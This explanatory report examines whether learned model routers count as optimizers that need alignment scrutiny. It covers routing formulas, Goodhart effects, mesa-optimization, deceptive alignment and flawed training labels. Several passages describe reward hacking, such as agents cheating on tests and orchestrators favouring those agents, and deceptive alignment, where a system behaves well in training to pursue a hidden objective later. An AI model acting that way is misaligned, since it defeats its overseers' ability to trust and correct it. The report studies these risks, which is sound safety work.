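# Whether a learned model router is an optimizer that needs alignment scrutiny

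## What a model router does and why its alignment is disputed

A model router is software that chooses which of several AI models will handle a request. The models are usually large language models, which take in text and produce text or code, and they differ a great deal in price and ability. A large model may fix a bug that a small one can't fix, but both can correct the spelling in an email, and the large one costs many times as much to run. A router is meant to save money by sending easy requests to the small model, while still sending hard ones to a model that can handle them.

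A router's pool is the set of models it can choose from, and K is the number of models in that set. The operator is the organisation that runs the router and sets its objective. A compound system is a product built from several models and tools, and its router is often the first part that every request passes through. Some operators write their routing rules by hand, but the dispute is about learned routers, which get their rules from records of how each model did on earlier requests.

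Routing became a large business in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a learned router in July after training it on more than 600,000 live requests. GitHub's Copilot coding assistant also uses a learned router, which was trained on conversations from 16 language families, according to GitHub's *Getting more from each token*.

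### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant with a pool of three models to fix a test that fails only on Windows. The router first uses a small neural network to turn the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar requests get similar embeddings.

The router then estimates each model's chance of succeeding on the request. The simplest method is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k past requests whose embeddings are closest to the new one's and averages the model's results on them. Other designs train a predictor. *R2-Router* (2026), for instance, puts small networks for each model on top of a shared encoder, and each network outputs a value between 0 and 1. No model has answered the request yet, so these estimates are guesses based on the request's wording and any accompanying context.

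The router then subtracts a charge for cost and sends the request to the model with the highest remaining score. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, give the score in a form that covers much of the field:

U(λ; q, m) = (1 − λ)·p(q, m) − λ·c(q, m)

Here q is the request and m is one of the K models. p(q, m) is the predicted probability that m answers q correctly, and c(q, m) is the cost of sending q to m, rescaled to be comparable with a probability. The operator sets the cost weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the router picks whichever model seems most likely to succeed, and at λ = 1 it picks the cheapest.

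Some invented numbers show how much rides on λ.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost c | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Easy request: predicted success p | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Score U at λ = 0.1 | 0.715 | **0.767** | 0.755 |
| Score U at λ = 0.5 | **0.375** | 0.315 | −0.025 |
| Hard request: predicted success p | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Score U at λ = 0.1 | 0.265 | 0.470 | **0.665** |
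| Score U at λ = 0.5 | 0.125 | **0.150** | −0.075 |

With λ at 0.1, the router sends the easy request to the medium model and the hard one to the large model. When the operator raises λ to 0.5, the router sends each request to the next smaller model. The predicted chance of success on the hard request falls from 85% to 55%, even though the router's predictions for each model stay the same.

The same rule appears in other papers in different notation. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) pick the model with the lowest expected loss plus λ times its cost. If loss means the probability of a wrong answer, 1 − p, this is the formula above divided by (1 − λ). Their λ equals λ/(1 − λ) in this report's notation, so it ranges from zero to infinity. They prove, under a mild technical condition, that no other rule achieves a lower average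 loss within a given average budget. The proof assumes the router knows the true probabilities, but a real router uses estimates, so the strength of the guarantee depends on their accuracy. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) puts the weight on quality instead of cost, which changes every model's score by the same amount and so does not affect the choice.

Commercial routers can look different on the surface. O'Keefe and Volkov describe two stages in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. A predictor named Compass gives each turn of the conversation a complexity score between 0 and 1, and turns on the simple side of a threshold go to an inexpensive model. For the rest, a second component compares how the stronger models have done on that kind of work and looks for the mix with the largest expected gain that keeps the average cost per turn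 within a budget. The threshold and the budget take the place of λ, and Cursor sets them differently for different modes, which customers choose between.

### Kinds of router

The one-shot router described above makes a single choice before any model has produced output. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the request to a stronger one only if the first answer looks inadequate, so it can use evidence that a one-shot router doesn't have. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys both and notes that production systems often combine them.

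Some routers keep learning after deployment. Most of those that *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) lists are contextual bandits, which pick one model for each request and get feedback only on that model.

An orchestrator does more than a router. It splits a task into parts, writes instructions for other models and decides when to stop. Some systems fall between the two. *ProgRouter* (2026) describes one of them, MasRouter, as choosing the models, the role each will play and how they will collaborate.

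### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers AI Gateway, a service that sits between its customers' software and the companies that supply AI models. Cloudflare added a router to the service on 30 September 2026. Its *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that runs on Cloudflare's own network and balances expected output quality against the price of tokens, the chunks of text by which suppliers bill. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories or scores them.

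According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores each request on its complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model from Anthropic, at a third of the cost. Many customers would accept that trade, but some clearly should not. The benchmark figure is an average, so it doesn't show which tasks account for the extra failures.

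The score for stakes has no counterpart in the formula above. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how stakes carry over through a long agent session, in which a model works through many steps on a user's behalf. For example, a message as simple as "Yes, go ahead" could approve the deletion of a customer database forty messages into the session.

### Proxy objectives and the Goodhart effect

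A router learns from a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what users need, because nobody can record that need directly. In research, the proxy is often whether an answer matches an answer key. O'Keefe and Volkov explain that Cursor uses what the user does next, counting a move to another task in the model's favour and a correction against it.

A proxy is useful when a goal is hard to measure, but selecting hard on the proxy separates it from that goal. This is called the Goodhart effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats the usual slogan that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a telephone helpline manager wants callers' problems solved, but that is hard to count, so the manager counts calls closed per hour instead. The number is informative at first, because staff who know the product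 finish sooner. Then the manager ties bonuses to it, and staff notice that they can also close a call by transferring a difficult caller or telling the caller to restart the machine and ring back. The number of calls closed per hour rises, but fewer problems get solved.

How strongly a system selects for a flawed proxy matters as much as how flawed the proxy is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. A model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For the two common answers, the reward rises with quality, so anyone checking a sample would think the reward was sound. Drawing answers at random gives an average quality of about 0.74, while always taking the answer with the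 highest reward gives 0.4, the worst of the three. Without the third answer, always taking the highest reward would give the best answer every time.

Selection pressure is a chooser's ability to shift outcomes towards what its objective scores highly. The chooser in the example doesn't need to want anything. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly summarizes the research on proxies, saying that the gap between a proxy and the intended goal widens with selection pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer's intent.

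Routing has its own version of the flawed reward. Many routers treat a request's complexity as a sign that a cheap model will fail on it. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, tested this on three of Google's Gemini models in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*. It compared a hand-written complexity score with a control that cost the same but shuffled which request went to which model, and the score did not do significantly better. LiteLLM's other router, which goes by the meaning of the request, did significantly better than the shuffle. At the same saving of about 58%, it got 82 of 90 exact-match questions right, against 71 for the complexity score. This is a vendor's test of a hand-written rule on a single family of models, so it is weak evidence about a trained classifier like Cloudflare's. It does show that a plausible proxy can carry almost no information about whether a cheap model will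 fail.

### The two positions

People who want routers to get alignment scrutiny, meaning checks for whether an AI system might pursue the wrong objective, argue that a flaw in the router's objective affects every request, while a flaw in one model affects only the requests sent to it. The usual safety tests would miss the router's flaw because they examine models one at a time, and every model in the pool can pass while the router keeps sending requests to the wrong one. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues more generally that good behaviour in each component does not guarantee control of the whole system. It discusses language models that interact with one another, so applying its argument to a router that only picks one of them requires further justification.

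They also worry about the content of the objective. In the formula, p(q, m) counts a wrong answer about a film and a wrong answer about a drug dose as the same failure. *RADE* (2026) proposes that a router designed for safety should weigh the severity of a possible failure as well as predicted quality, and should still be able to escalate after a model has answered. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestrators that don't cheat themselves can still favour agents that cheat on their tests. This is some evidence that a coordinating component can go wrong without misbehaving itself. Users also have difficulty noticing patterns in a router's choices. Cursor, for example, hides which model answered each request unless a team's administrators choose to show it.

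The other side argues that a router poses very little danger. A one-shot router writes no text, calls no tools and makes no plans. It is a myopic learner, rewarded only for the immediate result of each choice, so training does not favor sacrificing immediate reward for a later advantage. It can only choose among K models that the operator has already vetted, so the worst it can do with a request is pick the least suitable of them.

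Trained routers also don't seem to be very good at choosing models. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods and concluded that routers mainly learn which models are strong on average, and much less about which model suits a particular request. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes benchmark averages of about 68% for the best single model and 72% for the best router. An oracle router, a hypothetical one that sees every model's result before choosing, would get about 92%. Some people argue that a component designed to raise the score is unlikely to be a dangerous optimizer if it adds only four points. They are extending results about accuracy to safety, which these studies didn't measure.

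Some go further and argue that routing helps alignment. Not Diamond's *Networks of diverse models can aid alignment* argues that a network of smaller models is easier to audit than one large model, because people can inspect and restrict the messages between them. Not Diamond sells a router, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Both arguments depend on facts about the particular product. The first holds only if the proxy leaves out something users care about and the pool contains a model that scores well by leaving it out, like the rare third answer in the example above. The second holds only if the router is small and myopic and the pool is short and vetted, which isn't true of every product. OpenRouter's catalogue had 400 models. O'Keefe and Volkov want Cursor Router to learn from production outcomes and update continuously, and its past choices would then shape the data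 it learns from.

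## Deciding whether a router is an optimizer

People who think routers need little scrutiny often say that a router is only a classifier, and their opponents reply that it is an optimizer. Researchers haven't agreed on what an optimizer is, and some routers qualify under one definition but not another. A reply in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls the distinction an open research question and treats it as a matter of degree. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that an AI system's goals and beliefs have yet to be precisely defined.

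### Training, taking a maximum and searching over plans

Some of the confusion comes from using the word "optimization" for three processes. The first is training. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the router's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the router's score on past requests. This is clearly optimization, but it usually finishes before the router goes into use. The people who run the training optimize too. For example, Lu and colleagues tried various architectures and settings for each routing method and kept whichever did best on a separate set of validation requests.

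The second process is choosing among the scores each time a request arrives. In Lu and colleagues' terms, the router's predictor scores the models and its selector picks the highest score. With a pool of three models, the selector compares three numbers.

Searching over plans takes much more work than choosing from a given list. A chess program considers a move, the possible replies and its own next moves, and compares where they lead. It has to generate these plans itself, and their number multiplies with every extra step. An orchestrator might do something like this, but a one-shot router can't, because it only names a model.

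### Bottle caps and internal search

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* argues that something isn't an optimizer just because a goal does much better with it than without it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap would, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed. Filan's liver raises his bank balance, since he couldn't earn money without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. If effects were enough, a router would be an optimizer of anything it happened to help, such as its operator's share price.

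The test can also miss real optimizers, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose an operator keeps a spare router that would take over if the main one failed and would do equally well. Removing the main router would then not change the results, even if the main router was an optimizer.

Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed one based on internal structure. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, and neither, in general, is a neural network that classifies images. Training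 optimized the network to make few errors, but the network does not optimize anything itself.

A network could, however, learn to run a search that nobody programmed. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the network that runs its own search is a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. Their example is a network that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the network might learn to look for red things, and nobody would notice until it was placed in a maze with blue doors.

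They also give a toy model of when this is likely. Training has a budget P of optimization power. It can spend the budget on tuning the network's responses directly, but must then divide it among N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) on building a search into the network, which then contributes x in every situation. Each situation gets a total of

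(P − f(x))/N + x

and training favours the x that makes this total largest. Suppose P is 1,000 and a search worth 10 costs 200 to build. With 5 kinds of situation, each gets 200 without the search and 170 with it, so the search is a waste. With 50 kinds, each gets 20 without it and 26 with it.

A one-shot router with three models has only three possible responses, so N is at most 3 and an internal search would gain little. This argument is weaker for a catalogue of 400 models. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect less mesa-optimization when a network has to answer quickly and can't store intermediate results. Both conditions usually apply to a small routing network that runs before any model can start work. It would be surprising to find a mesa-optimizer in an ordinary trained router.

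### Reaching a target despite disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead looks at how a system behaves over time. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414. A bottle cap again doesn't qualify, because water that gets outside the bottle doesn't go back in.

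Flint's example of an AI that isn't an optimizing system is a network that identifies faces in a single pass. A one-shot router works the same way. If it sends a hard request to a small model and the model fails, nothing in the router corrects the mistake.

The answer changes if the system includes the people who maintain the router, and Flint recommends looking at whole systems. Flint compares asking whether a liver is the part that optimizes to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Suppose a supplier changes one of its models in a way that makes it worse at legal questions. The operator's records show more failures, so staff retrain the router and it sends legal questions elsewhere. The system made up of the router, records and staff returns to the target, which the router alone would not do.

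Flint also considers whether a tiny change can give a system a new target. In a router, changing one number, the cost weight λ, can redirect a large share of requests. But Flint's definition fits one-shot choices badly. A program that calculates the best option in one step has no path to disturb, yet many people would still say it optimizes.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the work on mesa-optimization, Abram Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can evaluate many options and only its final output matters, while a control process gets one attempt and everything it does along the way has consequences. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers selection, but it includes a controller only if the controller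 contains a search.

A router with an explicit score does both selection and control. Comparing predicted scores is selection, because it takes almost no compute and the router can check every model. Once the router sends the request, it is doing control, since it gets one model's answer and can't find out what the others would have done. Demski suggests judging selection by how well a system picks options within its own model of the world, and control by what really happens.

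Routers perform very differently on these two standards. A router that checks all K scores always finds the highest, so it couldn't be any better at selection. But even the best routers' results in the world fall far short of the oracle router's. A router that has already compared every option needs better predictions, rather than more searching, to close this gap.

Demski's borderline case is the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. All the options stay available, which resembles selection, but Demski counts it as control because every trial has real consequences. When a router's trial goes badly, a user gets a worse answer.

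### Agents and the process that creates them

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse can go left or right on ice. Because the ice is slippery, it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse has a 70% chance of getting it by heading right and a 30% chance by heading left. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time instead, a mouse that had learned about the change would head left. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

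Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they say that a policy learned from rewards generally isn't an agent once training ends and its parameters stop changing, but that the policy and its training process together are.

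An operator could try this on a router by secretly swapping the small and large models behind their names. A router with fixed parameters would keep sending hard requests to the small model until it was retrained on new results.

Kenton and colleagues give another example that applies to the claim that a router is only a predictor. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. Someone who treats only the critic as an agent may conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, since the critic is rewarded only for accurate predictions. Kenton and colleagues disagree, because the actor and critic together choose actions for the reward those actions bring. A router is similarly divided into a predictor and a selector. Even if the predictor is a harmless classifier, the router may not be harmless once the selector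 acts on its predictions.

### Five designs compared

These definitions give different answers for different routers. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) describes a version of nearest-neighbour routing that takes a vote among the models that did best on similar requests, instead of averaging past results. The table uses this voting version. The table's trained classifier chooses a model directly from the request, while the explicit-score router applies the formula with the cost weight λ.

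| Design | Does it search for a high score? | Does it recover from disturbance? | Selection or control? | Does it adapt if its choices have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | No, it searches for similar requests | No | Selection took place when the operator compiled the records | Only if the operator updates the records |
| Trained classifier | Almost certainly not | No | Selection took place in training | Only with retraining |
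| Explicit quality-minus-cost score | Yes, among K models | No | Selection among predictions, then one attempt in the world | To new prices if it receives them, otherwise only with retraining |
| Bandit that updates in use | Usually, among K models | Yes, within limits | Control, usually with selection inside | Yes |
| Orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning | Possibly, among plans | If it replans after seeing results | Control, perhaps with selection inside | Partly, if its instructions describe the change |

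The difference between the first and third rows is small. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns each input's correct output separately, like a table, can never be a mesa-optimizer, and a lookup by vote is close to that. If a programmer replaces the vote with average scores and a penalty for cost, the router uses the same records to search explicitly for the highest score. The results may barely differ. In Lu and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour routing averaged 76.95% across five benchmarks, and Zooter, which Li lists as a classifier, averaged 77.01%.

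It is also hard to tell a classifier from an explicit-score router by watching its choices. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes BaRP, a router that takes a weight for quality and a weight for cost with each request. Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost from $0.074 to $0.015 without retraining. BaRP subtracts cost from quality only during training. In use, its network turns the request and the weights directly into a probability for each model, and the router picks the model with the highest. These probabilities reflect what earned rewards in training and aren't separate estimates of quality and cost. An observer might assume that BaRP still does the subtraction in use, so an auditor has to read the code to tell the two designs apart.

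BaRP's full name, "Bandit-feedback Routing with Preferences", can also mislead. Wei and colleagues simulated the feedback from existing benchmark records, and the router is fixed once in use, so it belongs with the trained classifiers. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that can belong in the fourth row, because it starts from records of how every model did on each request and can then keep learning from the results of the models it picks.

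A bandit like that can recover from disturbance, because new feedback would gradually correct its estimates if someone scrambled them. This works only while it keeps trying models that look bad, since it can't learn that a model has improved without sending it requests. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* explains that LinUCB, a standard bandit method, deals with this by choosing the model with the highest optimistic estimate. Uncertainty therefore counts in a model's favour.

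The orchestrator's row is the least certain. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to direct seven others. Given a problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies an instruction, the model that will carry it out and the earlier answers that model may read. In training, a plan earned 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right.

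There are 19,607 ways to assign seven models to between one and five steps, not counting differences in their instructions. Training searched among plans, because it sampled several for each problem and reinforced those with better rewards. It's less clear whether the finished Conductor searches. It reasons in writing before it gives a plan, but it could be comparing alternatives or producing the sort of plan that worked in training, and either could produce good results.

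The basic Conductor commits to its whole plan at the start, so it can't respond if the second step goes wrong. A later version can call itself, check the result and either write a new plan or stop. *E3-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator that replans throughout a task using the results so far. Both systems come much closer to Flint's optimizing system. Nielsen and colleagues also gave the Conductor extra training with random subsets of its model pool, listing the available models in its instructions. It learned to adjust its plans to the models it had, which is some evidence that it can adapt without further training.

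For systems like these, a graded measure may be more useful than a yes or no. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − baseline result) / (full-use result − baseline result)

The baseline is an agent that doesn't use its capabilities. Suppose random delegation would solve 40% of tasks, full use of an orchestrator's capabilities would solve 80%, and the orchestrator solves 70%. Its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it gains 30 of the 40 percentage points possible over random delegation. An orchestrator that solved only 50% could still score 1 if that was the most its capabilities allowed, so poor results don't prove that a system is weakly goal-directed.

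### Goodhart effects without internal search

A router that isn't an optimizer may still need alignment scrutiny. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that optimize for unsafe objectives. They assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Demski thinks that a powerful control process could be severely misaligned without any internal search.

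A lookup table is enough to produce a Goodhart effect. Suppose a tutoring service has two models. Model A gives hints, and 60% of its students finish the exercise, while 50% can solve a similar one the next day. Model B gives away the answer, so 90% finish but only 20% can solve a similar one the next day. The operator records who finishes, so the lookup table sends everyone to Model B. Compared with choosing between the models at random, this raises the share of students who finish from 75% to 90% but lowers the share who can solve a similar exercise the next day from 35% to 20%.

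The lookup searched only for similar past requests. The harmful selection happened earlier, when the operator chose what to record and assigned each kind of request to the model with the best record. A printed list of those assignments would have done the same damage. An operator would be right to say that the router isn't an optimizer, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the students.

Still, a router doesn't search over plans. One of the main worries about mesa-optimizers is deceptive alignment, in which a system has a different objective from the one it was trained on but behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it pursue its own objective later. A nearest-neighbour lookup can't do this, and a small one-shot classifier is very unlikely to. An auditor of either can therefore examine the records and the proxy objective instead of looking for a hidden plan.

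### Optimizers that pose little danger

It is also a mistake to infer that a router is dangerous because it is an optimizer. Read literally, the definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers any program that compares three scores and returns the highest, as well as a website that finds the cheapest flight. *Two senses of “optimizer”* distinguishes programs that solve an optimization problem inside a computer from systems that optimize something in the outside world, and argues that this is a difference in kind. Picking the highest of K scores is the first kind of optimization, but it starts to resemble the second when user feedback changes the scores or when the system can act repeatedly to bring about a result.

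Calling a router an agent doesn't make it dangerous either. A bandit that chooses between two cheap models for spelling corrections would adapt if one got worse, so it counts as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the worst it can do is correct spelling badly. The same algorithm deserves much more attention if it chooses which model answers questions about drug doses.

An explicit optimizer may be safer than a classifier that does the same job. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programming a search into a system could make training less likely to create a hidden one, and would let people specify the objective directly. In an explicit-score router, an auditor can read the formula, change λ and calculate which requests would go to a different model. A classifier trained at one fixed balance between quality and cost encodes that balance across its parameters, where it is much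 harder to inspect.

The formula's choices are only as good as the predictions it uses, though. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training data leaves a learned objective underdetermined in unfamiliar situations. If a predictor trained on short English questions gives a small model a 95% chance of handling a long contract in Polish, the selector will use that figure like any other and send the contract to the small model.

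## Comparing the router's training signal with what users need

A router learns to make predictions from labels, which record how well each model did on past requests. To find out what a router selects for, an auditor can trace one label back to who or what scored the answer, what kinds of request they scored, how many answers the score is based on, and what the operator discarded before training. The auditor can then list what a user would want from that answer and cross off whatever the label captures. For a question about a drug dose, the list might include whether the dose is right, how much harm a wrong dose would do, and whether the answer states any uncertainty, none of which a thumbs-up reliably captures.

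### RouteLLM's labels

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early learned router whose labels are easy to trace. The human votes among the labels came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues took 80,000 of these comparisons. On average, any two given models were paired in fewer than 0.1% of them, too few to learn from, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They then discarded the answers and kept only the request and the winner.

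They also made synthetic labels. For about 120,000 requests, GPT-4 compared its own answer with one from Mixtral, a much cheaper model, for about $700 in total. About 1,500 more labels came from checking both models' answers against the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

The router learns from these labels to estimate the probability that the strong model would win on a new request. It sends the request to the strong model if this probability is at least α, a threshold between 0 and 1, and to the weak model otherwise. The operator chooses α by running the router on a sample of requests. If 30% of them score 0.62 or higher, setting α to 0.62 sends about 30% of similar traffic to the strong model. That share will change if users start asking different things.

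The win probability estimates how often voters prefer the strong model's answer, which can differ from the chance that the weak model will fail. Suppose 70% of voters prefer the strong model's version of a thank-you note because it sounds warmer, though both versions are fine. Suppose also that the weak model leaves out a dangerous interaction when answering a question about mixing two medicines, but only 55% prefer the strong model's answer because few voters know enough to notice the omission. With α at 0.6, the router sends the thank-you note to the strong model and the medicine question to the weak one.

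Votes also don't record how much better the winner was or whether the loser would have been good enough. English accounted for 81% of the Arena conversations, so the labels contain little evidence about most other languages. Pooling models into tiers seems to have done less damage than one might expect, since the routers also worked well without retraining for two newer pairs of models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

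The routers' performance depended heavily on where their training labels came from. Ong and colleagues measured what share of requests had to go to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models. On MMLU, random routing needed 50%, and four routers trained only on Arena votes needed between 45% and 56%. Adding the 1,500 MMLU labels, less than 2% of the training data, reduced this to between 35% and 41%. On grade-school maths problems, the routers trained only on votes all did slightly worse than random. Ong and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difference between these tests and what people ask on Chatbot Arena.

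Later routers changed the labels. The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 kept learning from measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when users switched models. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) asks each model the same question repeatedly, because most routing labels are based on a single answer, which may have been correct by chance. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) trains a router directly on the ranking of the models, because small errors in predicted scores can change that ranking and leave the smaller models unused.

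Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, treat votes as biased and use a smaller set of expert labels to correct them. They estimate

Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q)

where m(q) is the strong model's average advantage on request q according to experts and η(q) is its advantage according to voters. They then add Δ(q) to the votes. If voters put the advantage on questions about medicines at 0.1 and experts put it at 0.4, every vote on a similar question gets an extra 0.3. This could fix the example above, but only if the operator pays experts to label enough questions of that kind.

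### Four signals

Most routers learn from some mixture of human preferences, graded correctness, scores from another model and user behaviour. An operator can improve a router's results on any of these signals while making users worse off.

When a router is trained on pooled human votes, the majority can outvote people with different needs. Suppose 90% of voters like answers with tables, while 10% use screen readers that handle tables badly. The router will favour the model that makes tables, and its win rate will rise as the answers get worse for one user in ten. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) learns individual users' preferences instead, but its test on real people was small, with 40 people choosing among ten models' answers to 80 queries. Learning individual preferences also can't help someone who prefers a wrong answer because it sounds right.

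Graded correctness avoids that problem where an answer key exists, but it can reward guessing. Suppose Model A answers every question and gets 70% right. Model B gets 65% right and 5% wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 30%. A router rewarded for correct answers will choose Model A, which gives users five more right answers per hundred questions but six times as many wrong ones. If people act on the answers, they are worse off with Model A. *Switchcraft* (2026), which covers a router for requests that call software tools, reports one measure that counts abstaining as wrong and another that gives credit for it on impossible requests.

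Guessing also corrupts the labels. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), 79% of the routing questions came from multiple-choice tests, and 95% had only a right-or-wrong result from one run of each model. A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and each lucky guess by the cheap model becomes a label in favor of routing that question to it.

An objective that combines correctness with cost also rewards a router for saving the expensive model for questions with short answers. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that every correct answer counts the same, while long answers cost more to produce. In their tests, giving the expensive model the 20% of questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as giving it the hardest 20%, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. Someone who needs a long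 report would then get the cheap model, even though questions with longer answers tended to be harder.

Another model's judgement is cheaper than an expert's and works on questions that have no answer key. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) checked one such judge against answer keys. On medical exam questions, the judge gave full marks to 88.8% of the largest model's answers, but the model picked the right option only 83.3% of the time. The judge was rewarding confident, well-organised medical prose. A router trained to raise this judge's scores can learn to choose the model whose wrong answers are most convincing.

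On MMLU, the same judge was too harsh, giving full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers when 82.1% were right. The largest model beat the smallest by 15.9 points on the judge's marks, but by 28.9 points on the answer key. A router trained on those marks would send too many of these questions to the smallest model. Some of the harshness came from the experiment's length limits, which cut off 65% of the MMLU answers. The judge was also one of the four models it was marking.

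*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) retrained its routers with a judge from one model family and tested them with a judge from another, and the methods kept the same ranking. The routers' gains were therefore probably not due to one judge's quirks, but both judges could score confident prose too highly.

User behaviour is the signal closest to real use, and it covers every request the product handles. But users can only react to what they notice. Suppose a coding assistant scores models as Cursor does, by whether users move on or make a correction. Model A fixes 80 bugs out of 100 and fails visibly on the other 20. Model B fixes 70, fails visibly on 10 and leaves a hidden fault in 20. If every visible failure leads to a correction, Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 90%. Routing everything to Model B would therefore improve the score but leave 20 hidden faults for every 100 bugs. The score may also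 count users who give up in frustration as having moved on.

### Whether routers respond to difficulty or to subject

A router trained on sound labels can still learn the wrong thing if a feature that is easier to detect predicts those labels almost as well. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested whether routers trained on preferences respond to a question's difficulty or just to its subject. They used three RouteLLM routers trained on Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements: a matrix factorization router, which scores how well the numbers learned for a model match those for the request, and two language-model classifiers of different sizes. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models.

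If a router responds to difficulty, it should send easy questions to the weak model whatever their subject. Kassem and colleagues tested this with easy problems, including one-step arithmetic, beginners' programming exercises and easy problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode. For the RouteLLM routers, GPT-4o was the strong model and Llama-3 8B or Mistral-7B was the weak one. The table shows the percentage of each kind of request that went to the strong model.

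| Router | Simple arithmetic | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT (small classifier) | 98 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama-3 8B as classifier | 100 | 92 | 100 | 97.9 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 70 | 32 | 24 | 65.3 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64 | 30 | 7 | 79.5 | 70 | 10 |

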